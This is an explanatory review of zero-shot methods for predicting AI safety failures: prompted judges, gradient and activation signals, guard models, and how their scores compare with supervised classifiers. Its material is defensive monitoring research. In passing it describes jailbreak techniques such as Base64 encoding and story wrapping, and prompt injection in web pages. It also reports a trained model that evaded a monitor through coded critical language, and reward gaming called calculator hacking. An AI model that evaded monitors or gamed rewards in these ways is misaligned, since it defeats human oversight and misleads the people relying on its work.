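# Zero-shot prediction of AI safety failures: methods without labelled unsafe examples and how they compare with supervised classifiers

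## What does it mean to predict a safety failure without labelled examples?

Zero-shot prediction of AI safety failures means predicting whether an AI model (the *target model*) will behave unsafely, without training the predictor on labelled examples of the unsafe behaviour. A *safety failure* is an output or action of the target model that breaks a stated safety standard, such as a recipe for a poison, or a purchase that an AI agent makes because an attacker planted instructions to buy something in a web page. Most safeguards in use today are trained on labelled examples, and the research question is how much worse prediction is without them.

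The usual tool is a *supervised classifier*, a predictor fitted to examples that people have marked safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff curate thousands of examples under a written policy and the classifier has to infer the policy from the labels without receiving it. A *guard model* is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled prompts and responses to work as a supervised classifier. Well-known guard models include Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

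A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes much less computation to run. Its input is the target model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trains two kinds of probe, and the simpler one has just 3,584 weights on a model with seven billion parameters. It adds almost no computation, since the target model computes the activations anyway.

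### Why labels run short

Attackers keep inventing new *jailbreaks*, which reword or wrap a harmful request to try to make a model comply. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out that any fixed set of labels also leaves out harmful behaviours that nobody thought to include and inputs from subject areas the model has not met before. A classifier fitted to one collection of unsafe examples may do badly on all three.

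Labels also go out of date when the target model is replaced. A probe fits the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe and, normally, new labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels each, and tracked an error that runs from 0.5 for guessing down to 0 for a perfect probe. With few labels, every model's probe was close to guessing. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the larger of their two probe designs needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best attainable error on a model with half a billion parameters. It needed about 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Larger models therefore need fewer labels, but the labelling has to be repeated for every new release and every new harm. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier also has to be retrained when the policy changes.

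Labelling costs even more if the labels must be fine-grained. To stop a bad answer halfway through, you would ideally have a label on every token (a word or piece of a word). In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such labelling prohibitively expensive and subjective, since whether a word is harmful often depends on text far away from it.

Some failures are so rare that examples are hard to collect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often one misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's own traffic. Calculator hacking, their name for a way of gaming the training reward, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations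 with GPT-5.4. At that rate, finding 100 examples would require going through about 280,000 conversations, even though OpenAI already knew to look for this behaviour.

Labelled examples are hardest to get for failures that nobody can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. One of their cases is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues lean towards the view that the model had picked up a reflex rather than that it was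 concealing something, given how narrow the training was, but they think only further experiments could settle it, so the transcript alone is not enough to label the example.

This last problem affects zero-shot methods as much as supervised ones, because testing whether a predictor works requires labels even when building it does not.

### Levels of supervision

In early machine-learning usage, "zero-shot" meant recognising a category that was absent from the training data, with the help of side information. For example, a system that has learned to recognise horses can identify a zebra if it also has the description "striped horse". Most people now use the term as Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, to mean that the model receives an instruction in plain language and no worked examples. They note in a footnote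 that "zero-shot transfer" is ambiguous, because people had also applied it to methods that left the model's weights unchanged but put examples in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues placed methods on a spectrum by how much task-specific data they use. Safety prediction needs a similar spectrum with more steps, because unsafe examples can enter a predictor in several ways.

The least information a predictor can work from is a *written description* of the failure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The developer supplies no examples for a new policy, but labels did shape the approach. OpenAI began by rewarding an internal model for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard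 models.

With *safe examples only*, one can build a one-class detector like that of Chen and colleagues, which flags whatever lies far from normal inputs.

The next level adds *a handful of unsafe reference examples*. *GradSafe* (2024) pairs each incoming prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely this gradient aligns with a stored reference from unsafe prompts and averages the similarity over the parameters that matter most for safety. GradSafe-Zero flags the prompt if this average passes a threshold. It is called "Zero" because it needs no training, though it still uses the unsafe reference. GradSafe-Adapt feeds the similarities into a logistic regression trained on labelled prompts, which makes it a supervised classifier.

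The next level up is *labels for a related behaviour*. The relation can be between kinds of prompt: *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on plain harmful requests and tests on jailbroken ones. It can also be between target models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on labelled hallucinations and jailbreaks from several language models, then applies it to a model it was not trained on. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call this zero-shot because none of the labels come from the new model. This kind of transfer is difficult because models are organised differently inside. LEMON uses attention maps, the tables of how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, which a model computes in many parallel "heads" at each layer. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared one hallucination signal head by head in two models with the same layout, the correlation was only 0.04,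 so they built a network that largely ignores the order of the heads. The monitor does transfer to a new model, but it still has to be trained on labelled failures from other models.

At the top are *labels for the behaviour itself*, the level of supervised classifiers and ordinary probes. Some methods with modest names also sit here. Fang and colleagues describe NExT-Guard as "training-free" and free of token-level labels, and both descriptions are accurate. The method takes an existing guard model and splits its activations into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations so that only a few features are active at once. It then has to choose which features to watch, and for each feature *j* it computes

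s_j = (mean on unsafe samples − mean on safe samples) / (standard deviation on unsafe samples + standard deviation on safe samples)

and keeps the highest-scoring ones, typically 32. No gradient training takes place, but the samples carry safe and unsafe labels, and the choice of features depends on them. The guard model underneath learned from labels too.

"Zero-shot" can mean no examples in the prompt, no training step, no jailbreaks in the training set or no labels from the new model. The word needs one meaning if scores are to be comparable. Here, a *zero-shot* predictor is fitted without labelled examples of the unsafe behaviour it predicts. This definition covers the first two levels and excludes GradSafe, LEMON and NExT-Guard. *Label-free* is a stricter term, meaning that no unsafe labels were used at any stage, including to choose the layer, prompt wording, threshold or sign (whether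 a high reading counts as danger or as safety). If someone tries twenty prompts on a labelled test set and keeps the best one, the resulting predictor is zero-shot but not label-free.

### Moments of prediction

How early a prediction comes is a separate matter from how many labels went into it.

The earliest time to predict a failure is before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) takes a dataset that developers plan to use to fine-tune a model and estimates how often the model will be unsafe afterwards. The next opportunity is after training but before release. Williams and colleagues take real conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour in these replies.

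Once a model is in use, a predictor can act before the model answers, using only the prompt and perhaps the activations the prompt produces. GradSafe and guard models that screen prompts work at this point. Classifying a request as harmful is not the same as predicting that the target model will comply with it. Testing a prediction of compliance requires *outcome labels*, which record whether the target model failed on each input.

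The last chance to predict a failure is while the model is answering. If a chat window shows words as they arrive, a guard model that judges the finished text acts too late, because the user has already read it. NExT-Guard scores each token as it appears and can cut the answer off. LEMON does the same, token by token or in small blocks, and adds less than 8% overhead to generation. Both look for signs of failure in the text so far. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), uses the partial answer to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can intervene before any violation appears on the screen. This makes it more predictive than a policy-reading model that judges finished text, but it is less zero-shot because it is trained.

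These examples also differ in what they predict. *From Data to Behavior* and Williams and colleagues forecast an overall failure rate; the others judge a single input or answer. Jones and colleagues connect the two through what they call the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If query *i* has probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure across *n* queries, with one answer sampled for each, is

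1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Suppose each of 10,000 queries independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. No single query would be worth blocking, yet the chance that at least one fails is 63%. A company could also know its failure rate precisely without knowing which conversation to stop. A forecast of the rate helps the company decide whether to release a model, but an alarm on a live conversation requires a score for that conversation.

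### What the scores mean

For example, a predictor might score ten cases. The four unsafe cases get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six safe cases get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

The most common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four unsafe cases here with each of the six safe ones gives 24 pairs. The unsafe cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all six safe ones, the case at 0.6 outranks five, and the case at 0.3 outranks three. The unsafe case therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

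But an operator has to pick a threshold and deal with the alarms it triggers. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe.

| Flag scores at or above | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Precision | Precision with ten times as many safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
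| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

If no false alarms are acceptable, this predictor catches half the unsafe cases. This is its *detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate*, here zero. With larger samples, one might allow false alarms on 1% of safe cases. Papers call the detection rate at that level TPR@1%FPR, short for true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

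The gap between the two measures can be far wider than in this toy example. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe for predicting whether an AI agent would carry out an attacker's instructions that it had just read in a tool result. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. This was just short of the 40 such cases that Gao had set in advance as the minimum for a sound test. The two results are also not directly comparable, because the AUROC scored single attempts, whereas the false-alarm limit applied to a case made up of ten attempts. A 5% chance of a false alarm on one attempt grows to 40% over ten independent ones. An operator who limits false alarms per task would still have to account for this increase.

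Setting the threshold also takes data. Gao's formula requires at least 59 independent safe cases for 95% confidence that a threshold will flag no more than 5% of future safe cases, and 299 for a 1% limit. Safe cases are easy to collect, so a zero-shot method can meet this requirement without using labelled unsafe examples.

*AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of unsafe cases caught), depends on how common unsafe cases are. Averaging the precision column above, a standard way to estimate AUPRC, gives 0.83. With ten times as many safe cases, the average drops to 0.59, while AUROC stays the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that this sensitivity makes precision-recall plots preferable when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and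 AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the two measures differ in how they weight mistakes, with AUPRC giving more weight to errors among the highest scores. They concluded that rarity alone does not make AUPRC the better choice. Errors among the highest scores matter most for a monitor that must raise few false alarms, but the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate measures them more directly.

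None of these measures tests whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. A predictor has good *calibration* if about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be unsafe. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 20/24, but if the original scores were well calibrated, the halved ones would not be. For forecasts of an overall rate, Williams and colleagues do the equivalent check by comparing the prevalence they predicted with the prevalence in real traffic after release.

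## Can a language model predict harm from a written description alone?

The simplest zero-shot predictor to build is a general-purpose language model with a description of the harm in its prompt. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. It has no training specific to the task, so its accuracy depends on its general training, the information in the prompt and, more than one might expect, the wording of the question.

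### How a prompted judge works

The developer writes a policy, which can be a single question, such as whether a request is harmful, or several pages of rules with definitions and exceptions. The developer then adds the item to judge, which may be a user's request, a model's answer or an action that an agent is about to take.

The easiest way to get a result is to have the model write a verdict. The developer can also ask it to write a probability in digits, or compute one from the model's output scores. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt requires the answer to begin with U for unsafe or S for safe, the developer can ignore all the other tokens and turn the two logits z_U and z_S into a probability:

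p(unsafe) = exp(z_U) / (exp(z_U) + exp(z_S))

Logits of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73.

The last step is to set a threshold. Many studies use 0.5, which requires no data. An operator who needs to limit false alarms can set the threshold using only safe cases, as with any other predictor, so the judge still needs no labelled unsafe examples.

### Judges against commercial products

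*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) provides some of the best-known evidence in favour of prompted judges. It introduced BELLS, a benchmark that covers 11 categories of harm. BELLS has 990 plain prompts, sorted into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbroken versions. Some jailbreaks are simple encodings such as Base64, some wrap the request in a story, and some come from an attacking model that keeps rewriting the request.

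They tested five products: NVIDIA's NeMo, Lakera Guard, ProtectAI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. They compared these with six general models, which received a short prompt asking whether the request was harmful or benign. The ranking uses a combined score:

BELLS score = 0.25 × detection rate on direct harmful prompts + 0.25 × detection rate on jailbroken harmful prompts + 0.5 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

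All six general models scored higher than all five products. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, followed by Grok 2 (0.896), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.890), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.851), DeepSeek V3 (0.839) and Mistral Large (0.825). The products ranged from 0.820 for NeMo to 0.646 for Prompt Guard. The formula is generous to systems that rarely raise an alarm, since a filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5. LLM Guard reached 0.700 with no false alarms, catching 79.9% of the jailbroken prompts and 0.2% of the direct ones. (The paper's main table shows these two rates the other way round, but its breakdown by harm category has LLM Guard missing nearly every direct prompt.)

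Mariaccia and colleagues think the "bitter lesson" applies here, which is the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. In their view, the products had learned the surface features of known jailbreaks, so they recognised some elaborate attacks but missed a harmful question in Base64 or in plain English. NeMo, itself a prompted judge, fits this explanation because it passes the request to GPT-3.5 with much more elaborate instructions than the six general models received, yet it did no better than they did.

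The result is weaker evidence about supervised classifiers in general. Meta built Prompt Guard to spot jailbreaks and planted instructions, so plain harmful questions are outside its purpose. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison, but Mariaccia and colleagues ran it only on the direct harmful prompts. It caught 63% of them, averaged over the 11 categories, while GPT-4 caught 85%. Detection rates alone cannot show whether Llama Guard is worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones or just has a higher threshold for flagging them. GPT-4 also helped label the data. People checked the harmful and borderline labels, and the team kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4, but I would put more weight on the results of the other five general models than on GPT-4's first place.

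All six general models did badly in one category, "expert advice". GPT-4 caught 30% of these prompts and DeepSeek V3 caught 3.3%, while Llama Guard 4 caught 46.7%. Instructions to judge only whether a request is harmful don't specify whether requests of this kind count as harmful, but a longer policy could.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and specialised systems have improved since. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ordinary harmful content, the best specialised classifiers and the best general models both detected 93–96%, with no significant difference between them, and both raised similarly few false alarms. The typical specialised system was about five times faster. On jailbreaks, the general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets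 and the lower median false-alarm rate, but the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much to run. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes, two dedicated detectors performed best.

Waibl and colleagues note that this pattern is not what one would expect from the bitter lesson. Within a model family, more capable models did not reliably detect more harm, although newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms. The tie on ordinary content may also be partly due to the test. The team removed borderline prompts, and strong systems of either kind can get nearly everything right when only clearly harmful and clearly benign prompts remain.

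### Judges against detectors trained for the task

A ready-made product may have been trained on data quite unlike the test data, so a classifier trained for exactly the harm in question is harder to beat. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's zero-shot judgements with this kind of classifier, on prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The judge was the largest model in the study, from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. After the user's prompt, the researchers added a question asking whether the dialogue contained information enabling biological harm, with a warning that harmful content might be disguised as fiction or in code words and an instruction not to be overzealous. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the answer "harmful".

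They compared this judge with detectors trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Some detectors were separate classifiers built on smaller models, which took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest model. Others reused the largest model, either by retraining its last layer or by training a probe on its activations. The test included about 2,500 prompts from human attackers that had led a Claude model to give a harmful answer. The score was the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, which emphasizes the range where a monitor would have to operate.

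Cunningham and colleagues plot the judge's score next to the others, but their written analysis ranks only the trained detectors. Retraining one layer worked as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% of the large model's compute. The better probes performed between the classifiers that use 2% and 9%. The judge also takes little compute, because the target model has already processed the user's prompt and only has to process the appended question. According to the study, a probe that uses the same question needs about 3% of the target model's compute.

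*WAtcher*, a robotics study by Shan, Ma and colleagues (November 2026), provides comparison figures for current frontier models. It tested whether a predictor can tell in advance that a robot's next movement will cause a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object. The researchers trained a small detector, Safe-Guard, on about 22,000 examples, which they labelled by carrying out each movement in a simulator and recording what happened. The labels therefore record outcomes, whereas the BELLS labels record only whether a request looks harmful.

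The test has 300 questions, 100 of them hazardous. Each of the ten judges received the camera views, the robot's position, the planned commands with an explanation of every number, and a general definition of a hazard. Each judge returned a probability of a hazard, and 0.5 or more counted as an alarm. Scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements passed, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. Safe-Guard scored 94.5%. A geometric collision check that used no learning but had the exact shapes of the objects scored 75.3%.

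Part of the problem was the form of the commands. Seven judges scored above 88% on collisions when the commands gave the movement of the robot's hand directly, but only the GPT models caught more than 5 of the 17 collisions when the commands gave target angles for the joints of two arms. Working out where an arm will end up from its joint angles requires geometry that Safe-Guard had learned from examples.

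Other errors came from reacting to a scene's general subject rather than its details. In one group of questions, a robot cuts vegetables beside a person, and the same cut is dangerous or harmless depending on where the person's hand is. Eight judges caught every dangerous cut, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the harmless ones. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) had found a related weakness in older models. They edited unsafe images just enough to make them safe, and gave the models a policy with all the information needed to tell the two versions apart. No model exceeded 76% accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 63%. The most common error was to call both images safe.

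Shan and colleagues then gave the three best judges more information, one addition at a time. The table shows their balanced accuracy in percent.

| Input | GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6-Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera views, robot state and commands | 73.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Plus predicted images of the outcome | 75.5 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| Plus the path of the gripper, drawn on the camera view | 77.5 | 78.0 | 74.0 |
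| Plus the task, exact rules and one labelled example per category | 79.5 | 81.0 | 76.5 |

Safe-Guard already had the predicted images in the original comparison, so it had an advantage in information as well as in training. The last row includes labelled hazards, so it is not zero-shot, and the best zero-shot result is 78.0%. The version of Safe-Guard in this part of the study scored 96.0%, so most of the gap remained.

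The gap nearly closed on four tasks that were absent from Safe-Guard's training data, where Safe-Guard fell to 77.0% and GPT-6-Astra with all the additions reached 74.4%. This sample had only 57 hazards, so the 2.6-point difference is within sampling error. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 hazards and Safe-Guard caught 36, but GPT-6-Astra also flagged 27% of the safe movements, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. Training on labels therefore gave a large advantage on familiar tasks and little or none on new ones. Safe-Guard is still much faster, adding 32 milliseconds to each decision, including the time to generate the predicted images, while the judges typically took 21 to 48 seconds.

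### Sensitivity to wording

A judge's score also depends on how the instruction is worded, even when the case is the same. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested 15 versions of the same instruction on seven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Every version asked for U or S as the first token, and the labels kept the same meaning throughout. One version asked the model to "decide whether" an image and a query were unsafe, another asked it to "classify" them, and some allowed a short explanation after the label. The researchers computed the probability of "unsafe" from the two labels' logits, using the formula above.

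The standard deviation of an input's scores across the 15 versions averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. If an input's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical change of wording can move its score from 0.25 to 0.75, across the usual threshold. Paraphrases that asked for the same output format accounted for 87% of the variation. The models were most often wrong on the inputs whose scores varied most.

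The scores were overconfident too. With a typical wording, the model's average confidence in its verdict exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. Weng and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities with the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. The typical wording did worse than that on all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

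Averaging the 15 scores corrected much of the problem without any labels. Suppose two wordings give a safe image unsafe probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20. Their penalties are 4.61 and 0.22, an average of 2.41. The averaged score of 0.595 has a penalty of only 0.90, because it is no longer confidently wrong. Mathematically, the averaged score's penalty can never exceed the average of the separate penalties. In the experiment, the averaged score also beat the single best wording in 13 of the 14 combinations, even when the researchers used the test labels to find that wording. Averaging three wordings achieved about 60% of the improvement.

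Averaged scores still ranked cases only moderately well, with a mean AUROC of 0.731. On the second benchmark, the averaged scores of five of the seven models had a worse log-likelihood than a constant prediction equal to the share of unsafe images in the first benchmark's training data.

Weng and colleagues also tried calibration with labels. They used 8,109 labelled images from the first benchmark, UnsafeBench, to choose one wording and fit a function that turns its scores into better probabilities. The judge is then no longer zero-shot, but it needs only one query per input instead of 15. On held-out UnsafeBench images, the calibrated single wording had a penalty of 0.546, compared with 0.566 for an average calibrated in the same way and 0.624 for the plain average. The calibrated average transferred better to the second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, where its penalty was 0.651, compared with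 0.680 for the single wording and 0.743 for the plain average.

Neither averaging across wordings nor calibration kept the false-alarm rate close to the 5% target on a second benchmark. The researchers had set thresholds to flag 5% of the safe training images. On new images from the same benchmark, the plain average flagged 6.0% of safe images and caught 29.7% of unsafe ones. On HoliSafe-Bench, it flagged 17.4% of safe inputs. The calibrated average also flagged 17.4%, and the calibrated single wording flagged 19.5%. An operator would have to reset the threshold using safe cases from the setting where the judge will run.

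All seven models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier judges. When Shan and colleagues reran their three best robot judges with the same wording, balanced accuracy changed by at most one point. However, in Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), which Weng and colleagues cite, paraphrasing the policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

### Judges that first imagine the consequences

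A judge that considers only the next action can miss harm that appears later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's own copy of Python to get a program running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it breaks other software that depends on the old version. The paper's guard for computer-operating agents, also called SafePred, has a language model predict what an action will lead to before judging it. Researchers call a model that predicts consequences a *world model*.

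SafePred first extracts rules from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule against drifting from the user's goal. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the rules, the task, the current plan, the recent steps and a text version of the screen. It describes the immediate effect on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any rules those effects would break. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, SafePred sends the agent an explanation, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

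The main tests of SafePred used an older agent, GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the world model. SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard, a guard that checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences, reached 93.0% and 92.9% respectively. The agent also completed more OS-Harm tasks with SafePred, 35% instead of 22%.

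It is less clear whether SafePred's predictions produced these gains. When Chen, Liao and colleagues had several guards label recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads a policy and makes no forecast, labelled 89.4% correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The two are nearly equal as classifiers, so SafePred's larger advantage in live tasks could come from the explanations and revised plans it sends back to the agent.

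*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined this question with newer models. Each agent ran without predictions, with a prediction tool it could choose to consult, and with a SafePred-style check that could block an action. In the table, safety adherence (0 to 100) measures how well the agent kept to permitted tools, files and information flows in digital office work. Safe success is the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with every safety check confirmed.

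| Agent | Adherence: no predictions | Optional | Enforced | Safe success: no predictions | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Enforced checks improved adherence for all four agents in office work, but in household tasks they raised safe success only for Gemini. Optional predictions made little consistent difference. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra never used the tool in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. Enforced checks also increased token use about sixfold in office work and threefold in household tasks.

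On recorded runs, several models were much worse at forecasting risky steps beyond the next action. Overall accuracy often didn't reflect this, because most steps are safe and a model can predict those correctly while missing many of the dangerous ones.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B in office work, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave an adherence score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a guard can look effective just because it obstructs the agent's work. When the researchers instead ran each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and reported the real result, adherence was 84.7, about the same as with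 ordinary predictions.

To control for this effect, Shan and colleagues' robot study included a test that blocked actions at random, as often as the guard did. In simulated scenes with randomised conditions, hazards occurred in 27.5% of trials without a guard, 25.0% with random blocking and 10.0% with Safe-Guard. Most of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore came from choosing the right movements to block.

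## Can signals inside the model give warning without a training set?

A model can contain useful information that does not show up in the verdict or probability it gives when prompted to judge safety. *GradSafe* compares two ways of using Llama-2, a chat model with seven billion parameters, to detect unsafe prompts from real users. When asked whether the prompts were safe, the model labelled so many harmless ones unsafe that its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 0.373. Using the model's gradients instead of its verdicts raised the score to 0.707.

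Methods that use signals inside the model require access to its weights or activations, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model. Most also need labelled examples, from two to many thousands, even when their names suggest otherwise.

### How GradSafe works

GradSafe starts with four reference prompts. The two safe ones are requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The two unsafe ones are a request for fake news about China and a jailbreak requesting a pornographic story. For each prompt, the method computes the gradient of the loss on the reply "Sure", where the loss is −ln of the probability the model assigns to that reply.

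A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. The researchers cut it into about 2.5 million slices, each matching one row or column of a weight matrix, and compared slices by their cosine similarity. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If g_s(x) is slice *s* of the gradient for prompt *x*, the reference for that slice is its average over the unsafe prompts A and B:

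r_s = ½ [g_s(A) + g_s(B)]

The gap between the unsafe prompts and the safe prompts C and D is then

gap_s = ½ [cos(g_s(A), r_s) + cos(g_s(B), r_s)] − ½ [cos(g_s(C), r_s) + cos(g_s(D), r_s)]

GradSafe keeps only the slices with a gap above 1. The researchers illustrate this with three slices:

| Similarity to the reference | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
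| Unsafe prompt B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Safe prompt C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Safe prompt D | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap | −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Only slice 3 passes. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only where the safe prompts' gradients point, on average, away from the unsafe reference. In Llama-2, about 200,000 slices pass, or 8% of the total.

GradSafe-Zero scores a new prompt by its average similarity over the set *K* of slices it has kept:

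score(x) = (1/|K|) Σ cos(g_s(x), r_s), summed over the slices *s* in *K*

In the example, a new prompt with similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.6, because the first two would not count. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so GradSafe-Zero would flag the prompt.

The researchers attribute this to safety training, which has taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They argue that making "Sure" more likely after such a request means undoing that training, which takes similar changes to the parameters whatever the request is about. The choice of reply affects performance as this explanation predicts. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that can look unsafe, GradSafe had an AUPRC of 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm sorry" and 0.687 with the neutral reply "I".

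### Did GradSafe beat a supervised classifier?

GradSafe became well known for outperforming Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built by fine-tuning a Llama-2 model of the same size. The comparison used two datasets, XSTest and ToxicChat. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 labelled prompts from real users, half of them reserved for testing.

| Predictor | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 |
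|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2, prompted | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |

GradSafe did outperform Llama Guard, but Llama Guard had not been trained on labels from either dataset, which made it easier to beat than a classifier trained for the task. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a collection of 13,997 prompts and responses. In-house experts labelled them under Meta's own policy, and three quarters were used for training. On held-out prompts from this collection, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945. On ToxicChat, which defines harm differently, Meta measured 0.626. Part of the drop arises because AUPRC tends to be lower when unsafe prompts are rarer, and they make up nearly half the prompts in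 Meta's collection but a much smaller share of ToxicChat.

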